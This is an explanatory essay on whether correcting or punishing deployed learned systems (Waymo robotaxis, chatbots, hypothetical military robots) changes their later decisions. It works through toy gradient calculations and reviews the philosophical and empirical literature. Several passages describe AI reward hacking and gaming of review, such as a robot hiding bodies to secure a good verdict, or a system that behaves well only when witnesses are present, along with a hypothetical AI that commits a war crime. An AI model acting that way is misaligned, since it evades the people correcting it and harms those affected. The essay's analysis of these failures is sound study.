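# Correcting and punishing learned systems after deployment: do later decisions change?

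## What it means to correct or punish a system that learns

A learned system is a program or machine whose behaviour comes from training on data or experience rather than from hand-written rules. Chatbots, coding assistants, robotaxis and many robots are largely learned systems. They still make mistakes after release, and people respond by retraining the system, patching its software, taking over the controls, barring it from certain places, or fining the company that owns it. A correction is any change that people make after a mistake to alter later decisions. People have to check case by case whether a correction does alter them, and the answer matters most when the next situation is similar to the first but not identical.

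### Where a parking ticket goes

On the morning of 10 November 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi drove around San Francisco with a parking ticket on its windscreen. Maxwell (2026) reported the sighting in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* and said it was unclear where the car had got the ticket.

This mistake is easy to follow. An officer noticed a badly parked car and left a ticket on it, with no driver there to read it. Waymo pays such fines through a fleet programme of the city's transport agency, so the ticket reaches its accounts department. The company then decides whether to do anything more. Engineers could add the ticketed stops to the driving software's training data, or leave the training alone and mark that stretch of kerb as forbidden on the cars' map. The company could also pay the fine and change nothing. Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and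 nearly $1M in fines* (2026) quotes Waymo's statement that its software "continues to learn from every mile traveled", but this does not establish which of these the company does.

According to city records in Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026), Waymo received 589 tickets in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and another 4,131 by 19 July 2026. The weekly average rose from about 80 in 2025 to nearly 145 in 2026. A good part of the rise comes from growth, since the company had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area in the summer of 2025 and more than 1,200 a year later, and more cars make more stops. But growth doesn't explain as well why so many tickets were issued at a few locations. Electrek lists 577 at 85 North Point Street, near Fisherman's Wharf, 369 at 150 Beach Street and 288 on a stretch of Drumm Street, together about 15% of the total since January 2025.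 If each ticket had changed what the cars do at that kerb, Waymo probably would not have received 577 at one address.

Austin shows the same pattern on a smaller scale, where 64 of 83 parking citations were for tow-away zones. The Next Web's *Waymo keeps parking in tow-away zones in Austin* gives the obvious explanation that every car runs the same software and therefore repeats the same misjudgement. The shared software also means that one successful correction would reach the whole fleet.

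Until recently, police in California had no official way to report a moving violation by a driverless car. When officers in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn in September 2025, they wrote no ticket, because they could ticket only a human driver or operator. Newsday (2025) reported that they contacted the company about a "glitch" and hoped it would reprogram the car. Since 1 July 2026, under California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), an officer can issue a notice to the manufacturer, who must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer saw a danger to others. The statute, in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*, adds that a notice creates no presumption that the vehicle is unsafe. Critics cited by Land Line pointed out that the law does not specify what happens to a company that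 gets one. A notice informs the manufacturer and the DMV of the mistake, but the car will repeat it unless one of them acts.

The department can restrict where the cars drive without help from the company's engineers. On 11 November 2026 it barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, three of the cars had entered a closed stretch of Route 101 six days earlier, and the department complained of "recurrent incursions" into construction zones that earlier fixes had not ended. In June, Waymo had filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) with NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator. Waymo blamed software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone. A ban takes effect at once and needs no diagnosis, but it does not change the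 software, so the same car back on the same freeway would make the same choice.

### Policy, weights and training

The car's policy would have to change. A policy is the rule, stored in the system, that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. It is implicit in the network's weights, so nobody can open the software and read it as a list. Weights are the numbers that determine how a neural network turns an input, such as camera images or a typed question, into an output. A large model has billions of them, and training adjusts them a little at a time to bring the outputs closer to what the trainers wanted.

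Fine-tuning, a common way to correct a model after release, means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Some fine-tuning gives the model good answers to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the system instead acts and receives a score for the action. A positive score, or reward, makes the action more likely in future, while a negative score, or penalty, makes it less likely. A penalty alone doesn't show which action would have been right.

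With chatbots, the score often comes from people indirectly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare outputs and choose the better one, developers train a second model to predict those choices, and that model's predictions supply the reward. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes this as a common arrangement in which developers collect the preferences offline, away from live use. The alternative is online learning, where developers repeatedly update the system with data gathered while people are using it.

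Every score is a stand-in for something else, so a system can get a good score, or avoid a bad one, without doing what the score was meant to measure. Researchers call this reward hacking. For example, if engineers penalise their self-driving cars for each parking ticket, a car is penalised only when it parks illegally and an officer sees it. The car could avoid the penalty by parking legally or by parking illegally on streets that nobody patrols, and the engineers could not tell from the tickets alone which policy it had learned.

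Deployed systems mostly don't learn while they are in use. Developers typically release a model with weights that stay fixed for as long as that version is in use. A user who rebukes a chatbot may well get a better answer a moment later, because the rebuke is now part of the text the model uses to compute its next reply. When the user starts a new conversation, that text is normally gone. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) make the same point about agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. They note that an agent that works out a difficult customer request today starts from zero when the same request arrives tomorrow.

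There are decent reasons for this. Tablan and colleagues mention the cost of training equipment, the need for new evaluation and safety checks with every update, and the risk of catastrophic forgetting, in which new training wipes out old abilities. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) identifies the loss of certification as the main obstacle. Test results, security reviews and outside sign-offs apply to one exact file of weights, so they don't cover a changed file.

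*OCRR* (Grassi, 2026) lists three choices for a practitioner who catches a mistake: ignore it, queue the correction for the next retraining, or update the model immediately. Developers can also leave the weights alone and change what the model reads, either by rewriting its standing instructions or by adding software that saves a note about the mistake and retrieves it when a similar request comes in. A rebuke has no lasting effect unless it leads to an update, an instruction or a note.

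### Three meanings of punishment

Punishing an AI system can mean imposing a sanction, giving the system a training signal, or charging the owner. Each can happen without the others.

Punishment in its oldest sense is a hardship that others impose on someone for doing wrong. It presupposes that the wrongdoer can be held answerable for the act, and philosophers dispute whether a machine could ever deserve such treatment.

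A penalty in training is a negative number attached to an output, and the update that follows lowers the probability of that output. It does not presuppose a wrong, since trainers also penalise outputs that wrong nobody, such as a losing chess move or a clumsy sentence. And a machine could commit what everyone agrees is a grave wrong without being penalised in training, if its owners switched it off instead.

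A fine on the owner works through people, if it works at all. Managers compare the fine with the cost of fixing the fault, then decide whether to put engineers on it. San Francisco fined Waymo $957,008 from January 2025 to mid-July 2026, or roughly $115 a ticket. Electrek quotes the safety researcher Phil Koopman as saying, "The amount of money for a ticket is nothing to Waymo." That seems right, and a much larger fine would presumably get more attention, but the system's weights would still stay the same until someone at the company changed them.

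Treating a training penalty like a human punishment does some harm, because people then expect it to work the same way. A driver who gets a ticket for parking in a tour-bus stand usually understands why, and will probably keep out of the taxi rank round the corner as well, because the same reason applies there. A penalty in training comes with no reason attached, and how far its effects reach depends on the mathematics of the update.

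### How far a correction spreads

Take a toy car, far simpler than any real one. It describes each possible stopping place by three features, and each feature is either 1 (present) or 0 (absent):

- a gap at the kerb long enough for the car
- a passenger within a few metres
- another vehicle already standing there with its hazard lights on

We call this list of three numbers x. The car also has a weight for each feature, and we call the list of weights w. The car multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results to get a score, w·x. It stops if the score is above 0.45. In this example, the weights start at w = (0.3, 0.4, 0.5).

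The car now stops in an empty tour-bus stand next to a waiting passenger. Here x = (1,1,0), the score is 0.7, and the engineers apply a penalty. The usual training rule changes each weight in proportion to how much the score depends on it, and for a score of this form that is just the value of the feature. So the update subtracts some multiple c of x from w. At any other place x', the new score is

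(w − cx)·x' = w·x' − c(x·x').

The change at x' is proportional to x·x', which in this example is the number of features the two places share. The results for c = 0.2 are below.

| Stopping place | Features | Overlap with the mistake | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same tour-bus stand, passenger waiting | (1,1,0) | 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Another tour-bus stand, passenger far off, a van standing there with hazard lights on | (1,0,1) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
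| Double parking beside a van with hazard lights on, no gap, passenger far off | (0,0,1) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The penalty lowers the score for stopping at the original stand by 0.4 and the score for stopping at the other stand by 0.2, and leaves the score for double parking unchanged. The car no longer stops at the original stand. It still stops at the other stand because that score is now 0.6, which is above the threshold, but a second identical penalty would lower the score to 0.4 and the car would no longer stop there either. The car would keep double parking however many times the engineers penalised it at the original stand, because the double parking score does not depend on either of the weights that the penalty lowers.

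A traffic officer would regard all three as much the same offence. But the update depends on overlap in the car's own features, and by that measure the double parking is unrelated to the mistake. A lawful bay with a gap and a waiting passenger has the same features as the bus stand, (1,1,0), so its score also falls from 0.7 to 0.3, and the car now drives past a space it was entitled to use. None of the three features records what is on the sign at the kerb, so no penalty can teach the car to tell the bay from the bus stand.

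Deep networks, which have many layers of weights, behave this way only approximately. They have no fixed list of features, because they form their own in training. Still, there is a close counterpart to x·x'. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), following earlier work by Ren and Sutherland, gives the effect of one training step at x on the model's log-probabilities at x' as

change at x' ≈ −η · A(x') · K(x',x) · G(x).

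Here η is the step size, G is how the training example pushes the network's raw output scores at x, and A converts changes in the raw scores at x' into changes in log-probabilities. K measures the overlap. It is the product of how sensitive the raw scores at x' are to each weight and how sensitive the raw scores at x are. In the toy car, the sensitivity of the score to the weights is x, so K is again x·x'. The formula leaves out a remainder that grows with the square of the step size. For language models, which produce one word-piece after another, the paper applies the formula only to the first piece.

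The approximation is often fair for modest fine-tuning of large models. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested it on 14 language tasks and found that fine-tuning often followed it when they phrased the task as filling in a missing word. *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* (2024) likewise limits the claim to many modern architectures, not all. K can also change during training. It stays nearly fixed in very wide networks trained in small steps, according to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), which also cites evidence that the relative influence of one example on another stays roughly stable in language-model fine-tuning. The toy car is therefore a reasonable guide to a small correction and a poorer one to a long retraining. In either case, nobody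 can tell how much two situations overlap inside a large network just by looking at the situations.

### Four tests

The remaining option is to test the system after the correction. Four tests cover most of what we want to know, and they apply equally to a car, a chatbot or a robot arm.

1. The same situation again. Does the mistake stop when the original circumstances recur?
2. Near variants. Does it stop in situations that resemble the corrected one without being identical, such as another tour-bus stand or the same question in different words?
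3. Distant cases. Does the correction reach situations that call for the same principle but look quite different, as double parking does?
4. Persistence without damage. Does the correction last through time and later updates, and does everything else the system did well stay as good as it was?

Succeeding when the same situation recurs is the minimum test of a correction, and a system could pass it by memorising a single case. The result also depends partly on when the system is tested. In *Feedback Adaptation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Bang, Yang and colleagues (2026) define "correction lag" as the time between the feedback and the point at which the system's answers consistently reflect it. They studied question-answering systems that look up documents before replying. A system that depends on retraining can keep repeating the error until the retraining is finished, and when the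 researchers shortened the training to save time, accuracy dropped sharply.

They also tested corrections that shared the intent of the test questions but few of their words. On one standard set of questions, retraining a system on the corrections raised its accuracy from 36.4% to 41.9%. Their own system, which stores corrections and retrieves them when a related question arrives, improved from 36.2% to 49.8%. Corrections therefore carry over to reworded questions, to a degree that depends on the method. However, these were factual questions, where the stored correction already contains the answer to the reworded question, and we should expect less improvement when correcting a habit.

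Distant cases are harder to test, partly because the tester has to decide what the correction was supposed to teach. A ticket for parking in a tour-bus stand might mean that the car should avoid that stand, all reserved spaces, or any breach of the parking rules. A tester who picks the broadest reading will find more failures than one who picks the narrowest, so a claim that a correction did or did not generalise means little unless the tester states which reading they used.

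Correcting a system can severely damage what it has already learned. Grassi took programs that sort bank customers' messages into 77 categories, withheld ten of the categories at first, and then corrected the programs one message at a time as messages from those ten came in. A simple online learner was 86.7% accurate on the new categories afterwards, but 0% accurate on the old ones. Someone who tested only the corrected behaviour would have judged the correction a success. A method designed to protect old knowledge by penalising changes to the weights that matter most for it stayed 94.6% accurate on the old categories but reached only 40.5% on the new ones.

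LoRA is a popular form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. *Learning through Discernment* cites research in which LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning but also forgot less. But in Grassi's experiment, a language model corrected with LoRA reached 77.1% accuracy on the new categories, while its accuracy on the old ones fell from 67.5% to 10.8%. The two findings can both be true, since LoRA can forget less than full fine-tuning and still forget a great deal. Grassi also updated the model after every correction without rehearsing old examples, and acknowledges that LoRA might have kept more of its old accuracy if the updates had included old examples or come in batches. Grassi's own system did well on both the new categories (88.7%) and the old (95.4%). It changes no weights, but stores each corrected message and sorts new messages by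 comparing them with the stored ones.

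## The robot that kills surrendering soldiers: can a machine be punished?

The idea of punishing a machine comes from an older question about who should answer for the harm it does. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what happens when it runs. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that we cannot do this with learning machines, because their makers and operators cannot, in principle, predict what the machines will do. Society could stop using these machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept a "responsibility gap", in which machines cause harm and no person answers for it.

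The argument works better for a first mistake than for a repeated one. A company may be unable to foresee that its robotaxis will stop in a tour-bus stand, but after several hundred tickets at the same kerb it can expect more, so unpredictability is a poor excuse for not fixing the fault. But a first mistake can be terrible, as in the best-known case in this debate.

### Three candidates for one war crime

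In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI bombing a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The AI knows the situation and the likely consequences, and Sparrow rules out targeting errors and confused orders. The AI also acts for a reason, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or to frighten other troops, test its weapons or avenge robots lost in battle. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should be charged when an AI does it.

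The answer matters a great deal to Sparrow because he thinks a just war requires that someone can be responsible for each death. He argues that we owe the enemy at least this much, and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why it happened. He concludes that it is unethical to use a type of weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible.

The programmers are the most obvious people to blame, but they may have warned the buyer that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets. In that case, whoever sends it into battle takes on the risk. A system that learns from experience may also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for these choices with blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

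Sparrow accepts that commanding officers are responsible for the errors of existing weapons. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire, for example, accepts that some shells will land in the wrong place and is responsible when they do. But if a machine really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence what it does without determining it, and at some point it becomes unfair to punish the officer for the machine's choice. Requiring a human to approve every strike would avoid the problem for a while, but Sparrow expects armies to drop the requirement as combat gets faster and enemies learn to jam the radio links.

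The remaining candidate for punishment is the machine itself. Sparrow suggests several things we could do to it: withhold its wages if it earns any, restrain it, damage it, send shocks through its sensors, or destroy it. In his view, none of these is punishment unless it makes the machine suffer in a way that moves us. A dead soldier's grieving relatives would not accept that a robot is suffering because nobody has oiled its gears. We would also have to feel that we had wronged the robot, and owed it something, if it later turned out to be innocent.

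A machine that met this standard would be a moral person, and sending it to war would be no better than sending a human soldier. Replacing soldiers with machines therefore spares us casualties that matter only if the machines cannot be punished. Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who act independently enough that their commanders do not control them but understand too little to deserve punishment. He concludes that using these weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

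The case against punishing the machine depends mostly on the claim that something that cannot suffer cannot be punished. Sparrow assumes this more than he argues for it, saying only that the most plausible theories of punishment require suffering. That requirement is reasonable if punishment is meant to give wrongdoers what they deserve, but it is less obvious if the aim is to prevent more prisoners from being bombed.

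### Guilt without pain

The philosopher Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, presses exactly this point. The essay, which also appeared in the online magazine The Gradient, starts from what Cogley calls the design argument:

1. Robots that work among people, in war or elsewhere, meet situations that no fixed set of rules covers, so they have to learn from experience.
2. When people face a new social situation, much of what they learn from is other people's criticism and the threat of rejection.
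3. A robot that is to do as well as people must therefore respond properly to criticism and blame.
4. Since every robot will sometimes make mistakes, it needs an internal state that turns the criticism into a revision.

Cogley calls this internal state "machine guilt". It has three parts: a representation that the robot did wrong, a representation of how serious the wrong was, and a mechanism by which these change how the robot rates its possible actions. Human guilt works similarly but also hurts. Cogley sees no reason why machine guilt should hurt, and suggests leaving out the mechanisms that produce pain in animals. The robots would also have only narrow abilities, just as the Go program AlphaGo can't play chess. They would therefore not be moral patients, meaning beings whose own welfare counts morally, and sending them into battle would not be like sending human soldiers.

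The third step of the design argument seems too quick. Robots need some way of correcting errors, but blame is only one way. Cogley approvingly describes Noah Goodall's proposal for self-driving cars. People score recorded and simulated crashes as morally better or worse, and engineers train a network on the scores. A military robot trained like this could improve a good deal without responding to an officer's anger.

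Cogley argues that the robot deserves blame if it has machine guilt. One function of blame is to mark an act as wrong, and the robot's act was wrong. Another is to get the wrongdoer to acknowledge the fault, which the robot can do by reporting that it is revising its representations.

Cogley concedes that punishment may by definition involve harm, in which case nothing we do to an unfeeling robot is strictly punishment. He therefore uses "punishment*" for doing the same sort of thing to a robot, such as disabling or destroying it to express condemnation, when this doesn't seriously harm it. Punishment* could still deter, restore trust, express condemnation and teach, which are the usual reasons for punishing people. With humans, we may have to cause the pain of guilt to get these results, and if we can get them from a robot without pain, that is better. Cogley thinks that people who object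 that the robot doesn't feel enough pain are expressing a sadistic wish that should not count.

A robot can't learn from being destroyed, so Cogley argues that engineers should build robots to learn from the punishment of others as well as from their own. But if a whole fleet runs the same software, one update could correct every robot without anyone destroying any of them.

Near the end, Cogley asks why engineers shouldn't just build a robot that revises its representations as soon as we tell it that it did wrong. He allows that they might, and that punishment* would then be unnecessary. He still thinks he has an answer to Sparrow, because the robot would *deserve* punishment*, and carrying it out would show the enemy that we take their deaths seriously. That may be a reason to punish* the robot for the sake of the relatives and the enemy, but punishment* is no longer needed to correct it,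 because whatever happens inside the robot after we tell it that it did wrong already does that.

### Which representations would it revise?

Cogley's argument therefore depends on the empirical premise that a machine will revise the *right* representations when people blame it. Cogley leaves open whether existing learning methods could produce machine guilt at all. Even if they could, the revision might still go wrong, and Sparrow's case helps show how.

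If the aircraft bombed the column because guarding prisoners takes resources, the fault lies in how it weighs lives against resources, and a proper correction should also stop it from abandoning wounded captives. If it was avenging lost robots, the correction should also protect civilians in the town where those robots were shot down. A penalty for the bombing alone would be the same in both cases. As with the toy car, how far its effect spread to other situations would depend on the network's own features. For example, the aircraft might learn to spare soldiers who wave white flags but still kill those who raise their hands.

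The robot might also learn too broad a lesson. In Cogley's version of the story, it attacks because its own side recently suffered heavy losses when an enemy unit faked a surrender. If a correction taught it to ignore every sign of a trick, soldiers on its own side would die.

Engineers can apply the four tests to this case in simulation by showing the corrected system the same column again, then a surrender by radio, then wounded captives, and finally lawful targets that it should still attack. They can then find out whether blame makes a machine revise the right things, which philosophical argument about guilt won't settle.

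*Punishing Robots*, another direct reply to Sparrow, distinguishes four functions of punishment. Switching a robot off incapacitates it, and reprogramming or retraining it counts as rehabilitation. Retribution is impossible without suffering. Deterrence is possible, the paper argues, because any useful military robot works towards a goal, and commanders can threaten in its orders to block that goal. Putting the deterrent in the orders mostly avoids the premise.

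One of its examples is an order to clear a house of armed opponents, with a 90% chance that the mission will count as a failure if any unarmed person dies. Let p be the robot's chance of clearing the house without killing anyone unarmed, and q its chance if it does kill. Its chance of an official success is p in the first case and 0.1q in the second, so it kills only if

0.1q > p.

Since q cannot exceed 1, the robot never kills an unarmed person when p is above 10%. This deters the robot without causing pain, and requires changing only the instructions it receives, not its policy.

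However, this order deters the robot only from killing the first unarmed person. After that, the chance of an official success is 0.1q no matter how many more die, so the order gives the robot no reason to spare them. The paper describes a similar gap in another of its orders, which allows up to three such deaths. A robot that has cleared three rooms without killing anyone unarmed might throw grenades into the last one if only three civilians are in it. The paper recommends that humans stay ready to reset the orders as events unfold, which seems sensible but requires someone to monitor the robot.

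The robot in the 90% example is also trying to get a good verdict from a reviewer. Hiding the bodies would achieve that just as well as sparing the people, and would be an example of the reward hacking described earlier. The paper acknowledges that a machine might tamper with its own reward but doubts that this would be a serious danger in machines of the sophistication it considers. That is hard to accept, because a robot that can weigh a 90% risk of failure could presumably also weigh its chance of not being caught.

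*Punishing Robots* accepts the loss of retribution. It points out that countries often give it up for peace, as when the Allies granted immunity to Emperor Hirohito, and argues that saving soldiers' lives also outweighs retribution.

### Can a reinforcement learner deserve anything?

In the talk *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada gives a different argument against machine responsibility, based on where a machine's aims come from rather than on suffering.

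A reinforcement learner needs a reward function, a rule that sets how much reward each outcome earns, which the designer has to supply before learning starts. The agent learns from experience how much reward each action is likely to bring, and its policy follows from those estimates. In Sripada's toy example, cheese earns a reward and grapes earn none. The agent may end up with grapes by accident or because it doesn't know which path leads where, but an agent that knows what its actions lead to and makes no errors will always choose the cheese. It also can't learn to prefer grapes, because learning here means getting better at obtaining whatever the reward function rewards.

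If the reward function favours bad actions, the agent cannot knowingly and competently do good instead, and it cannot learn better aims. Sripada concludes that the agent is not truly responsible for the bad things it does, and calls this view "RL incompatibilism". The argument does not depend on whether the universe is deterministic.

Sripada considers several ways around this problem. Designers could add a second reward function that selects the first, but then the second one is fixed in advance. They could tell the agent to do whatever morality requires and let it reason about what that is. But another agent that starts with the aim of doing whatever its selfish interests require could reason its way to a moral principle and have no motive to follow it. Another reply is that in Bayesian learning, people with different initial beliefs tend to converge as evidence comes in, so aims might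 converge too. Sripada answers that beliefs correspond to the values an agent learns for its actions. The reward function corresponds to the standard of accuracy that beliefs have to meet, and evidence does not change that standard.

If Sripada's argument is right, it weakens Cogley's claim that the robot deserves blame. Cogley describes robots that form and revise their own values, but Sripada's argument implies that the most basic of those values come from the designer and don't change. Someone could reply that an agent can deserve blame without having chosen its basic aims, but that would make the dispute about desert in general, with robots as only one example. Sripada accepts that his conclusion also applies to humans if they turn out to be reinforcement learners, which he regards as an open empirical question.

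The forward-looking case for punishment mostly still holds. Machine guilt has to change how the robot rates particular actions, and a reinforcement learner does learn those ratings. Engineers can also get around the limit by writing a new reward function and retraining the system. Many learned systems are deployed without their reward function. For example, the model that scores a chatbot's answers in training plays no part in its later conversations.

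Sripada's point does matter for one sort of sanction. The aircraft might keep learning in the field, with a reward function that counts only military advantage, while commanders ground it for a week whenever someone reports a war crime. It could then learn that bombing prisoners gets it grounded for a week if there are witnesses. To teach it to spare prisoners when there are no witnesses, someone would have to change what it is rewarded for, because nothing in this arrangement would teach it that.

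### Responsibility as a practice, and the people behind the machine

Some philosophers think the debate holds machines to a higher standard than we hold each other. Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, argues that we mostly blame and praise people for their conduct, because we can't observe their motives. In Gogoshin's example, someone breaks a promise to help a friend move house in order to watch the end of a match. The friend's resentment hurts, which gives the person a reason to turn up next time, but a different reason from the promise itself. Blame and praise therefore mainly train people to follow moral rules reliably. If engineers can build a robot that follows them reliably, it would meet the same standard and could count as responsible.

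This makes human punishment more like a training penalty than the earlier comparison with a ticketed driver suggested. Gogoshin also says that blame directly influences only the kinds of behaviour that others have already seen. To influence other kinds, people have to add the moral reasons and principles behind the blame, and the ticketed driver already knew the reason for the rule.

Gogoshin holds that adults who *consistently* break moral norms lack the capacity that makes someone responsible. Oddly, this implies that Sparrow's aircraft might be responsible for bombing prisoners if it did so once, but not if it did so every week. That may be acceptable in a theory of who belongs to a moral community, but it doesn't help much in deciding what to do about the aircraft.

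According to Gogoshin, Daniel Tigard holds that responsibility comes in several forms, which depend on an agent's character, its regard for others or its judgements about what is worth doing. On this view, a machine could be responsible in one of these respects without the others. An AI that made judgements about what is worth doing, for example, might be answerable for them even if it had no regard for anyone. Gogoshin admits that robots could not fill every role, since they cannot feel condemnation, feel guilty or receive forgiveness in any full sense.

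Others would keep the sanctions on people and firms. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose argument Cogley summarises, treat military robots like bridges. If engineers properly build a bridge to withstand a 500-year storm and a 1,000-year storm destroys it, nobody is to blame. Armies may likewise use robots that endanger non-combatants less than all-human armies would, provided the risk is as low as technology allows. Cogley objects that we wouldn't excuse a human soldier's war crime just because the battalion was well trained, but he accepts the approach for current weapons and those likely in the near future. Henrik Sætra, cited by Lima, Cha and colleagues in *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021), argues that people who choose to deploy systems they neither understand nor control are responsible because they made that choice. This seems the most practical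 answer to Sparrow's worry about the officer, because it blames the officer for the officer's own decision.

*Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) reviews the legal debate over punishing AI. Gabriel Hallevy would extend criminal liability to AI as the law extended it to corporations, with deletion in place of execution and useful public work in place of community service. Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch grant that punishing an AI could express condemnation and deter other developers from building similar products, but they think the drawbacks outweigh these benefits and would rather designate a "responsible person" who is liable for the AI's crimes. Joanna Bryson and colleagues warn that companies could shift their own liability onto the machine. *‘Hard AI Crime’* argues that some advanced AI agents could plausibly meet both the physical and the mental element of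 a crime. It finds the main obstacle in the principle of culpability, because criminal law also requires a blameworthy agent and many theories cap the punishment at the degree of blame. None of these proposals changes the machine itself, though Abbott and Sarch's responsible person would have a motive to get it changed.

### Do people want to punish robots?

Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, identifies a problem that would remain even if courts settled liability. People want retribution when something terrible happens, but when a robot is responsible, there may be no suitable target for it. One danger is that the public will scapegoat an undeserving programmer or manufacturer. The seriousness of the problem depends partly on what people want, which researchers have tested directly.

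In the largest of these studies, Lima and colleagues gave 3,315 US residents a story about a harmful offence in medicine or war, committed by an AI program, a robot or a human. The offender was either supervised or fully autonomous. On a scale from 0 to 3, participants gave the machines an average punishment of 1.42 and the humans 2.41. Those who read about a machine also rated what punishing it would achieve, on a scale centred on zero. They doubted that punishment would satisfy retribution (−0.89) or deter the machine from future offences (−0.75), but tended to think that the machine could learn from its wrongdoing (+0.55). A demographically representative sample of 244 people gave similar results.

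People's wish to punish machines seems to have little to do with reforming them. Participants who believed more strongly that a machine could learn did not punish it more heavily (a correlation of −0.02), while those who believed more strongly in deterrence or retribution tended to do so (0.34 and 0.28).

*People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots* (Lee, Ruijten and colleagues, 2021) used an actual robot, a small humanoid called Nao. The robot told participants that it had seen a runaway mine train with four people on board and had not flipped a switch that would have saved them at the cost of one other life. It expressed guilt and shame to half the participants and reported the facts flatly to the rest. The researchers ran the study online with 108 Americans and 106 Dutch people, then in a laboratory with another 106 participants.

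The paper's title overstates the results. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average punishment rating for the four deaths was 2.64 among the Americans and 2.18 among the Dutch online group. Average blame was slightly higher, at 3.13 and 2.59. The claim that people punish the robot but don't blame it rests on statistical models that related the ratings to the robot's perceived capacities to think and to feel. In the online studies, these models were significant for punishment but not for blame. In the laboratory, neither model was significant. This is at most weak evidence of a mild wish to punish, which may disappear when people meet the robot.

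In *Punishable AI*, Rossmy, Völkel and colleagues (2020) had people punish a robot themselves. Twenty participants watched a six-legged, insect-like robot try to walk along a marked path, and had to punish it whenever it strayed so that it would learn. They scolded it in the first two rounds, shone a flashlight at its light sensor in the next two, and then had to break its legs one at a time. The robot trembled when they shone the light or broke a leg. Three participants refused to break a leg. Most of the others continued until the robot could no longer walk, often laughing nervously or asking the experimenter questions.

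The robot could not learn, and its steps were random. Before revealing this, the researchers asked participants how each punishment had affected its behaviour. Some did not answer for every punishment.

| Punishment | Thought it improved | Saw no effect | Thought it got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scolding | 6 | 11 | 0 |
| Flashlight | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| Breaking legs | 1 | 6 | 6 |

Half the participants believed that the flashlight had made the robot walk better. The group was small and mostly students, and the experimenter had told them to expect the robot to learn. But people who have just corrected a machine are likely to expect the same thing, so their impression that it has improved is poor evidence that it has.

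## Language models trained only on penalties

The walking robot whose legs people broke could not learn, so punishing it changed nothing. A reinforcement learning system does change after a penalty, and for a small policy we can calculate the change by hand. The calculation also helps explain a surprising result from 2025, in which researchers made language models much better at mathematics just by penalising their wrong answers.

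### What one penalty does

The toy car gave each stopping place a score and stopped if the score was high enough. Most policies instead choose among several actions at random, with a probability for each. They compute the probabilities from scores, or logits. If action i has logit z_i, its probability is

p_i = e^(z_i) / (sum of e^(z_j) over all actions j).

Policy-gradient methods, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, change the logits according to the reward r for the action that the system chose. In the simplest version, with step size η, the changes are

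- for the chosen action: +η·r·(1 − p_i)
- for every other action: −η·r·p_i

Suppose a car with nowhere obvious to stop has three options. Action A is to stop in a tour-bus stand (probability 0.6), B is to double-park (0.3) and C is to drive on to a lawful bay (0.1). The car chooses A and receives r = −1, with η = 1. The logit of A falls by 0.4, while B's rises by 0.3 and C's by 0.1. To get the new probabilities, we multiply each old one by e raised to the change in its logit, then divide by the total, which is 0.918:

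- A: 0.6 × e^(−0.4) / 0.918 ≈ 0.44
- B: 0.3 × e^(0.3) / 0.918 ≈ 0.44
- C: 0.1 × e^(0.1) / 0.918 ≈ 0.12

The probability of A has fallen by about 0.16, and B has gained 0.14 of that. The car now double-parks as often as it uses the bus stand. The penalty marks A as wrong but contains no information about which other action is right, so most of the freed probability goes to the action that was already next most likely, which may be a similar mistake.

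A further penalty doesn't help much. If the car double-parks next time and is penalized for it, the probability of A goes back up to 0.64, B falls to 0.24 and C rises only to 0.13. A single reward for C at the start would have raised its probability from 0.10 to 0.31, but the car has to choose C before anyone can reward it, and at first it does so only one time in ten.

Penalising an unlikely action can also make other actions less likely. Suppose C were the mistake, and the car received a penalty for it at the start. The probabilities of A, B and C would become 0.71, 0.26 and 0.03. B becomes less likely although nobody penalised it, and A gains more than C lost. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the "squeezing effect" and shows that it gets worse the less likely the penalised output was. According to *SPS* (2026), the same effect occurs in the reinforcement learning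 of language models and makes their answers less varied. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) proves that if several options are about equally likely and together hold nearly all the probability, penalising one of them mostly shifts probability to the others.

Because of the factor (1 − p), a penalty has little effect on a mistake that the system makes confidently. With two actions and the same step size, one penalty lowers an action's probability from 60% to 40%, but it takes about fifty penalties to lower it from 99% to below 50%.

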